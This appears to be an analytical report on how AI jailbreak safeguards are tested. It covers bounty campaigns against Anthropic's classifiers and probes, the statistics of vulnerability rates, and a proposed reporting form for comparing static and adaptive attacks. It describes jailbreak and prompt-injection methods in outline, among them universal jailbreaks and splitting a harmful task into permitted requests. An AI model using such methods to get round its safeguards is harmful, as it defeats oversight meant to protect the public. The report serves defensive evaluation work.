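According to Anthropic's web announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system over an estimated 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two and shared $55,000. One team had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic called borderline because the team had to supply parts of an answer itself. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for Anthropic and other companies, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak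 Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the prizes were $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first success using several different jailbreaks.

Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks. Both choices made the challenge easier. The count of 339 may leave out people who never passed the first question, since a chart in the announcement shows exactly 339 people passing it.

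### Four campaigns against four systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports on four later campaigns, one for each of the systems whose compute use appears near the start. Testers had eight target questions. The researchers counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, as graded by a rubric. They divided the number of these vulnerabilities by the number of queries because some systems received far more testing than others.

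The last column of the table gives exact 95% Poisson intervals, a standard way to express uncertainty about the rate of a rare event. This column is not in the paper.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
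| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

For $k$ vulnerabilities in $n$ thousand queries, the interval runs from

$$\frac{\chi^2_{0.025}(2k)}{2n} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{\chi^2_{0.975}(2k+2)}{2n}$$

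where $\chi^2_q(d)$ is the value below which a chi-squared variable with $d$ degrees of freedom falls with probability $q$. For the newest system, with $k=1$ and $n=198$, the upper end is $11.14/396 \approx 0.028$.

The measured rate fell by almost three quarters from the oldest system to the newest, but the two intervals mostly overlap. Overlap doesn't prove that the rates are equal, so a direct comparison is better. The two systems had 14 vulnerabilities between them, and the newest received 22% of their combined queries. If both had the same true rate, we would expect about three of the 14 vulnerabilities to be in the newest system. It would have one or none about 15% of the time, which is too often to rule out luck.

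There is even less evidence that the probe improved on the cascade before it. The two systems had six vulnerabilities in total. If their true rates were the same, the probe system would end up with one or none of them about half the time. The data are compatible with the probe system's true rate being anywhere from almost zero to about five times the cascade's.

Determining whether the cascade and the probe system differ would take a much larger campaign. If the true rates matched the measured ones, testers would need to send nearly 8 million queries to each system for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Comparing the oldest and newest systems would take about a million queries each for the same chance.

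These calculations treat queries as independent, which they aren't. One good tester may find several related vulnerabilities, and thousands of queries may come from someone trying variations on a bad idea. The intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

### Universal jailbreaks and discovery times

Anthropic's main result for the probe system is that nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got the model to answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers had found four in the oldest system and one in the system with a single exchange classifier. At the oldest system's rate, though, the 198,000 queries sent to the probe system would produce only about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of producing none.

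The result also depends on how strictly one defines "universal". A footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. By that standard, the one high-risk vulnerability found in the probe system was universal, since it got answers to at least six of the eight questions. The technique from the earlier example, which works on 80% of questions, would have an 80% chance of counting as high-risk but only a 17% chance of getting answers to all eight.

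Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also note that the vulnerability in the probe system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. This is weak evidence, because the minimum tends to fall as testers find more vulnerabilities. If discovery times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 33 hours, the shortest of five would average under 7 hours, and the shortest of 13 would average under 3 hours. Testers found only one vulnerability in the probe system, so its minimum is also its mean, and the mean for the cascade was 33 hours. The researchers acknowledge that measures other than the rate depend more heavily on how much testing a system received.

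### What else changed between campaigns

Even with much larger counts, the comparison would not isolate the effect of the detectors, because Anthropic changed other things too.

The most obvious difference is the guarded model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that, for the first two systems, this should matter little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. That is plausible for text classifiers, which run separately from the model, but less convincing for a probe, because a different model needs a different probe.

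Anthropic also replaced four of the original eight questions before the third campaign. This could easily change the number of techniques that get answers to six or more, because questions can differ widely in difficulty. Among the ten questions in the first programme, the easiest had passing answers in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four.

Some changes helped the testers. From the third campaign on, they received sample questions with the grading rubrics, and the maximum reward rose to $35,000. Many also had more experience by then. Anthropic (2025) announced a bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in May 2025 and moved its participants to Claude Opus 4 when it ended. These are the guarded models in the first two campaigns. These changes should have made the later systems look weaker than under the original conditions, so the true improvement may be larger than the measured one.

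Other changes could have made the later systems look stronger. Anthropic replaced API credits with free access, so testers had less reason to limit their queries. If they then sent twice as many queries for each idea, the rate per query would halve even if the safeguards were no better. Anthropic also cut the rewards for techniques that worked on fewer questions. Someone with a technique that worked on six of the eight might have been less inclined to report it, although it would have counted as high-risk.

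Anthropic counted only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so the total may also omit the queries behind a successful attack. A skilled tester who prepared an attack offline and rarely triggered the classifiers could fall below that limit.

### What the four campaigns support

The campaigns give moderate support for exchange classifiers. All three later systems use an exchange classifier, and together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older pair of classifiers. If the true rates were the same, a split at least this favourable to the later systems would happen a little under 5% of the time. The grouping is natural, but choosing it after seeing the results somewhat weakens the evidence.

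They also put an upper bound on how vulnerable the probe system was to these testers. The upper end of its interval is about one high-risk vulnerability per 36,000 queries. At that rate, an attacker of similar skill who sent a few hundred queries would be unlikely to find one.

The most useful result may be that the probe system uses about an eighth of the cascade's computing power, and the campaign found no sign that it was less robust. A developer could reasonably prefer the probe system for these reasons, but a test that found one vulnerability can't show that the two systems are equally robust.

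### Hours and people who quit

Anthropic estimates the probe campaign at 1,736 hours. The researchers divide the server logs into five-minute blocks and count every block in which a tester sent a query. This method would count only ten minutes for a tester who sends one prompt, spends 40 minutes practising on a home-made text classifier and then sends another, but it would count the whole night for a tester who leaves a script running overnight.

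In the first programme, Sharma and colleagues corrected for this by asking 69 testers how long they had worked and setting the block length to match their answers. They estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Removing queries that arrived too fast for a human changed the estimate by less than 150 hours. But the researchers note that self-reports can be too high. The times for finding each vulnerability in the later campaigns are also self-reported.

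Total hours don't show how the time was divided among testers. If ten people worked 170 hours each, the probe system withstood ten serious attempts. If 340 people worked five hours each, hardly anyone spent the 30 hours the one successful tester needed. Developers should publish the hours for each tester, including those who gave up, so readers can estimate how success depends on persistence.

Many testers have good reason to give up. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first programme, or about $20 per estimated hour of work (range $13 to $29). The public challenge paid about $15 an hour. These are averages, and a few people received large payments while many earned nothing. A professional who makes no progress in the first few days would probably do better to look for ordinary software flaws. The developer would then lose some of its best testers before they had spent much time on the test.

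### Rewards for breadth

Anthropic and OpenAI pay most for techniques that work on every question. They reason that a novice trying to build a weapon would need help with many steps. But testers look for the jailbreaks that pay, so these bounties provide little evidence about narrow jailbreaks.

When Anthropic published its first results, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, since a partial one would still have revealed worrying gaps. His criticism of the headline seems right, though Anthropic did pay for partial success in that programme, based on how many questions a report answered. Later campaigns put even more emphasis on universal jailbreaks by shifting money towards them. Anthropic also added a 5% bonus for each "strong pass", which gave testers some incentive to improve their answers, but a much weaker one than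 their incentive to cover more questions.

Breadth is only one of four axes on the severity scale Anthropic proposed after the Fable 5 dispute. A tester who found a reliable way to get one extremely dangerous answer might earn little from a biology bounty, and might not report it. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has opened a HackerOne programme for reporting potential Fable 5 jailbreaks, and its announcement doesn't require them to be universal.

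A result of zero jailbreaks can also be ambiguous. SC Media reports that a private bounty for Fable 5 drew 2,000 submissions and no jailbreaks. Testers in the public bounty for the same model found two narrow ones. The private testers may have found nothing, or only narrow techniques that the rules did not count.

### Attackers outside the programme

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that outside experts using automated tools found universal jailbreaks in the cascade. This is the clearest evidence that a bounty can miss such jailbreaks, since the bounty testers found none.

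Nobody could have predicted this from a statistical interval based on the bounty results, because such an interval applies only to people like those who took part. The bounty testers could have used automated tools too, and some may have. But good tools take time to build, and bounty testers earn nothing if the attempt fails. An expert on a salary or a contract can spend weeks on the work because they are paid either way.

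The paper has no similar footnote about the probe system. Experts may have tried and failed to break it, or they may have spent less time on it. Bounty testers sent it about a third as many queries as they sent the cascade. Outside experts beat the cascade after a larger bounty had failed to, so the smaller bounty's failure to produce a universal jailbreak is not a good reason to expect that experts would fail against the probe system.

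Contracted testing can fill some of these gaps. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, which spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and no complete exploit using Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, the testers split a task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows. In four of those, they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well without Fable.

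A bounty for universal jailbreaks would probably have paid nothing for those four sessions, since each approach worked only for its own task and none relied on a forbidden answer. The testers had reason to report them because Anthropic was paying for their work rather than for a particular kind of success. Their 74 hours of testing are too few to replace a large bounty, so a developer should use both paid testers and a bounty, and publish the hours, queries and rules for each.

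## What a report must state for adaptive and static results to be compared

Readers often can't compare two attack success rates, because one counts attempts and the other counts questions, or because the testers used different thresholds, graders or guarded models.

Suppose testers attack a system that has a probe and a text classifier. They make 60 attempts at each of 100 harmful questions and succeed at least once on 60 of the questions. The developer could describe the same 6,000 attempts with any of these invented rates:

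| What the developer counts | Successes | Out of | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions with at least one success | 60 | 100 questions | 60% |
| Successful attempts | 180 | 6,000 attempts | 3% |
| Successful attempts, with the pass mark raised from half to three quarters of the unguarded model's detail | 120 | 6,000 attempts | 2% |
| The same, rescored at thresholds that block ten times as much harmless traffic | 60 | 6,000 attempts | 1% |

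All four rates are true, but the last is misleading. The attackers adapted to the deployed thresholds, not the stricter ones, so rescoring their attempts is only a static test of the stricter thresholds. A reader also can't convert the 1% into a rate per question. The 60 remaining successes could be spread over anywhere from one to 60 questions, so the rate per question could be anywhere from 1% to 60%.

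The guarded model can change the rate too, as it did when Nasr and colleagues tested the detector PIGuard with two different models.

### The reporting form

A report on a system with a probe and a text classifier should include these ten items.

1. System version and decision rule. Give the versions of the guarded model, the probe and the text classifier, the test dates, and the rule that turns the scores into a decision. Providers often update closed models without announcing it, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out, so a product name doesn't identify what the testers attacked. If they attacked a stand-in, name it.

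2. Operating point. Give the share of harmless traffic that the system blocks, and describe that traffic. Using the same thresholds for two detectors isn't enough. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, applied one set of thresholds to several automated safety judges. One attack got past 56% of the blocks made by a judge built on GPT-6 Astra, but only 9% of those made by Jev, a commercial product from TypeSafe AI. However, Jev also flagged 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the language-model judges, so it may have resisted the attack partly by blocking more of everything.

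3. Target questions. State how many there are, what they cover, and how many the unguarded model can answer. For its Fable 5 tests, Anthropic designed tasks that the older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of ability. Also state which questions the success rate leaves out. Li and colleagues count only harmful inputs that the judge flags when there is no attack. Jev flagged 62% of phishing emails, and the most effective forgery got 29% of those through. If the emails that Jev already missed stayed missed, its total miss rate rose from 38% to about 56%.

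4. Pass mark and grader error. Give the pass mark, and compare the grader's verdicts with human ones. The grader should also differ from the text classifier under test. Rando and colleagues warn that if the two are similar, an answer that fools the classifier will probably fool the grader as well, and the test will record a harmless answer. In the extreme case, a developer could use the grader itself as the filter and get a perfect score.

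5. Knowledge and access for each layer. Place the attacker on the access ladder separately for the probe and for the text classifier. Li and colleagues use three levels: an attacker who sees only decisions, one who also knows the questions the judge asks, and one who buys access to the judge and practises privately. An outsider can reach that last level against a text classifier that is on sale, but not against the probe of a closed model.

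6. Budget and stopping rule. Count live and local queries separately, give the hours for each tester, and explain why the test ended. A developer may patch whatever the testers find and repeat the test until a round finds nothing. If each round has a 70% chance of finding a jailbreak and the patches make no difference, the developer still has a 66% chance of a clean round within three tries. The report should therefore include every round.

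7. Results for each layer and for the whole system. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures describe the model's own refusals. OpenAI also runs activation classifiers and other detectors, so the remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which attacks get past the whole system.

8. Breadth. For each technique, state how many target questions it worked on, with a dated severity rating if there is one. If a single technique accounts for all the successes, one patch might stop them all. If every success needed its own technique, patching one would barely change the rate.

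9. Uncertainty. Give an interval, the number of independent testers, and how much the result varies when nothing has changed. Li and colleagues sent each judge the same unaltered inputs repeatedly and counted how often its answer changed, so that they wouldn't mistake ordinary variation for the effect of an attack. In a later test with 50 requests per judge, an adaptive search got 11 of them past GPT-6 Astra but only 5 past Jev. They acknowledge that this difference could be due to chance.

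10. Withheld information. List what the developer has left out, and who has seen it. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a result that the developer kept secret from a test that it never ran.

### What the gap between static and adaptive results means

The static and adaptive tests should use the same system, questions, grader and thresholds, so that any difference between the two rates comes from the attacks. That difference can still have several causes, because an adaptive attacker usually makes more attempts than a static set contains and may start with better techniques.

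A third run can separate some of these causes. In this run, a "blind" attacker has the same tools and makes as many attempts per question as the adaptive one, but receives no feedback and knows nothing about the safeguards. The gap then has two parts:

$$S_{\text{adaptive}} - S_{\text{static}} = (S_{\text{adaptive}} - S_{\text{blind}}) + (S_{\text{blind}} - S_{\text{static}})$$

Suppose the static set succeeds on 2% of questions, the blind attacker on 15% and the adaptive attacker on 60%. Extra attempts and better tools account for 13 points of the 58-point gap between the static and adaptive results, and adaptation accounts for the other 45. Jain and colleagues made a similar comparison by running the same attackers with and without memory of earlier rounds.

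A large gap means the detectors recognise the recorded attacks much better than new ones. The static score is then a poor guide to security, but it is still useful for checking whether an update has broken something that used to work. OpenAI uses both kinds of test on GPT-6 Astra, retesting the model with jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and running new rounds of automated attacks.

A small gap between adaptive and static results is harder to interpret, because the attacker may be bad at adapting. Testers can check this by running the same attacker against a detector with known weaknesses. If the attacker can't beat that detector either, its failure against the system being tested is weak evidence that the system is robust.

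### A detector tested both ways

*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, August 2026) reports paired results. Its detector, CAD, protects AI agents against prompt injection by scoring each sentence in the material an agent is about to read and deleting those that look like planted instructions. The score depends on the sentence itself and on how much removing it changes a numerical summary of the user's request and the surrounding text.

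The researchers compared CAD with ten other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks. The static attack was a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack, AutoDojo, repeatedly rewrites the planted instruction in response to the defended agent's behaviour. The table shows some of the results for agents running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of static attack | Success of adaptive attack |
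| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.8% | 59.6% | 52.5% |
| Segment | 57.1% | 53.8% | 22.9% |
| DataFilter | 64.2% | 12.8% | 33.8% |
| PIGuard | 44.5% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
| CAD | 57.6% | 0.0% | 8.0% |

The adaptive attack succeeds more than three times as often against PIGuard as against CAD, although the two look equally secure on the static attack alone. PIGuard also serves as the known weak detector. AutoDojo's ability to get past it shows that the attacker can adapt, which makes CAD's 8.0% attack success rate stronger evidence of robustness than it would be alone. On AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, the success rate rose from the static to the adaptive attack, from 3.5% to 8.6% for CAD and from 4.2% to 17.8% for PIGuard.

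In the first two rows, the adaptive attack did worse than the fixed template against an agent with no defence, and less than half as well against Segment. A real attacker could use the template instead, so the success rate against Segment should be at least 53.8%. For the same reason, 8.0% is best read as a minimum for CAD. Testers can largely avoid this problem by starting the adaptive search from the static attack and keeping the original whenever no rewrite does better.

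The row without a defence also gives a baseline for each attack. CAD reduced the static attack's success by 100% and the adaptive attack's by about 85%.

Liu and colleagues handle the operating point well by plotting attack success against completed tasks at a range of thresholds. A reader can pick an acceptable loss of usefulness and see the corresponding rate of attack success. They also retrained CAD on data with different shares of reworded attacks. Some versions reduced AutoDojo's success on AgentDojo to zero with a modest drop in completed tasks, but AutoDojo is only one automated attacker, and others might still succeed.

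The paired results can't be compared with those from another paper. AutoDojo's 26.7% against PIGuard is far below the 49% and 71% that Nasr and colleagues measured, but the guarded models and the attacks were both different. The paper's table also has no confidence intervals. CAD is a text detector tested alone, so these results can't show how adding a probe would change the gap.

### AISI's principles

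The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* cover a developer's whole decision to rely on a set of safeguards, not just the attack test. In five steps, the developer states what the safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, documents the evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

The principles and the form agree on many points. AISI asks developers to describe the attackers they have in mind and the assumptions they make, which matches the item on knowledge and access. It accepts static tests on existing data as well as attacks by people and automated systems. It also wants outsiders to gather or check some of the evidence, and considers retesting necessary because new jailbreaks keep appearing.

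AISI also asks the developer to set a requirement before testing, which the form does not include. Without one, nobody can say whether a success rate of 8% is a pass or a failure. AISI's principles also cover measures to keep dangerous people from using the system and to keep the safeguards effective over time. A developer should therefore use the form to record its attack tests as part of AISI's process.

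A report on a system that uses both a probe and a text classifier needs extra information. AISI's examples of evidence include attacks on "either all safeguards combined or individual components", but for a joint system the developer needs both kinds of test, because neither can replace the other. The five steps also leave out the decision rule and the attacker's access to each layer, though both can change the result even when the detectors stay the same.

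### The form applied to a system card

Developers publish much of their safety testing in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The table applies the form to the cyber chapter of Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.

| Item | Status | What the chapter contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Version and decision rule | Partly filled | The probe and classifier stages and how they connect, but no weights or thresholds |
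| 2. Operating point | Missing | No false-alarm rate for the cyber detectors |
| 3. Target questions | Mostly filled | The kinds of task and their difficulty, but not the number |
| 4. Pass mark and grader error | Partly filled | Success means completing the task, but there is no error rate for the grading |
| 5. Knowledge and access | Partly filled | What several attackers could do, but not whether they saw each layer's scores |
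| 6. Budget and stopping rule | Partly filled | Attempts, hours or turns for most tests, but no stopping rule |
| 7. Layers and whole system | Half filled | Results for the whole system only |
| 8. Breadth | Filled | Separate findings for universal and task-specific jailbreaks |
| 9. Uncertainty | Partly filled | Frank caveats, but no intervals in the text |
| 10. Withheld information | Missing | No list of omissions |

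The missing operating point matters most, because a system that blocks nearly everything will also stop nearly every attack. Two other figures for Fable 5 give a rough idea of its false alarms, but neither is the false-alarm rate of the cyber detectors. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Another chapter of the system card gives a refusal rate of 0.01% on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. The first figure covers all of Fable 5's new safeguards and all traffic, including any misuse. The second probably doesn't count requests that the system passed to a weaker model, because the user still got an answer.

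The card does state which system each group of testers attacked. In the public bounty described earlier, participants made roughly 100,000 attempts against Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Opus 4.8 had the same text classifier as Fable 5 but a separate probe, which Anthropic had trained on the same data using Opus 4.8's activations. The result is therefore better evidence about Fable 5's text classifier than about its probe. Only the private bounty, with 2,000 submissions, tested Fable 5 itself. Anthropic acknowledges that the two systems are not identical, that participants had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and that they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block.

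The chapter contains both static and adaptive results, but they don't form a pair:

- On ExploitBench, a fixed benchmark for writing exploits, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs.
- An outside partner sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.
- Anthropic's automated attacker, described earlier, got Fable 5 to complete about 5% of its tasks.

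The difference between the 0% and 5% results doesn't measure how much adaptation helps, because the partner asked single questions while the automated attacker worked through tasks with many steps. The ExploitBench result can't replace either test, since nobody was trying to avoid detection. The safeguards also took 27 turns on average to flag a run, and Anthropic doesn't state how far the model had got by then. To produce comparable results, Anthropic could run the 30 public jailbreaks on the automated attacker's tasks, with the same check for success.

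Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 provides some of the missing details. For the automated attacker, Anthropic describes an automated check of whether each task succeeded and reports eight runs per model. It had also removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded a grader that looks for cheating, so it retested Fable 5 and three other models. Retesting was right because the 5% from June is no longer comparable with the new results. On the new version of the test, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

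Fable 5.1's card also shows why a static score can stop being useful. The detectors flagged essentially everything in a fixed collection of harmful cyber examples, so scores on it can't measure further improvement. An automated attacker from Gray Swan extracted useful information for 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 clearly harmful ones. If each harmful question counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper bound on the attacker's success rate for harmful questions is about 3%.

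The newer card gives block rates for defensive coding, which partly covers the operating point, but Anthropic sampled those sessions from cyber-related traffic, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The card still has no separate results for the probe and the text classifier. Neither card describes the current product, because Anthropic released the next version in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

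### What to publish and what to share privately

Parts of a complete form would help attackers. Results for each layer show which detector is weaker, and the exchanges that a detector missed show what gets past it. If the exact target questions became public, testers in the next bounty could tune their techniques to them. Working attack texts are the most dangerous to publish, and readers don't need them to compare two results.

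Most of the other items are safe to publish. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing whether a rate counts attempts or questions, how often the grader is wrong, how many hours the testers worked, or how wide the confidence interval is. The false-alarm rate also reveals little, since customers can estimate it by using the product. Even the numerical thresholds are of limited use to an outsider who can't see the scores.

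Developers already publish some details that sound sensitive. Anthropic disclosed the weights of its January 2026 ensemble, and later published a detailed list of which harms it did and did not design Fable 5's classifiers to block. TypeSafe AI publishes the exact questions and thresholds it recommends for Jev. Its documentation also warns that hostile input can change Jev's answers, but Li and colleagues point out that it gives no figures. This is backwards, because TypeSafe AI discloses questions and thresholds that attackers can use but not the error rates that customers need.

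Secrecy also protects developers from embarrassment. A company that finds its probe adds nothing has a commercial reason to call the result sensitive, and outsiders can't tell whether it also has a security reason. This is a strong argument for letting someone independent see the full results.

AISI's principles allow this. Developers don't have to share every detail with everyone, but AISI sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise the full justification and in publishing a redacted version. The public version of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is similarly redacted, and one section covers the scope of the redactions. Anthropic also worked closely with the US government on the classifier it built after Amazon's unpublished jailbreak report.

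Private disclosure can replace publication only if the tester or auditor publicly states what it saw. The tester or auditor should name the system version, list the items it received, confirm that the published figures match the full results, and say whether it reran any of the attacks. It can also describe sensitive results in general terms, for example by confirming that switching off the probe at least doubled the attack success rate, without revealing either rate. Outsiders learn much less from an announcement that a developer has "shared details with the government".

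Under this arrangement, a developer can still stop cooperating with a government tester, and an auditor paid by the developer may hesitate to publish bad news. Access also doesn't make results comparable if the method keeps changing. AISI tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, but it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long agentic tasks. In a statement in Anthropic's system card, AISI warned that the effort its testers needed was not "directly comparable" to its tests of other models' safeguards. A government tester that sees several companies' systems is in the best position to compare them, but it would have to fill in the same form each time.
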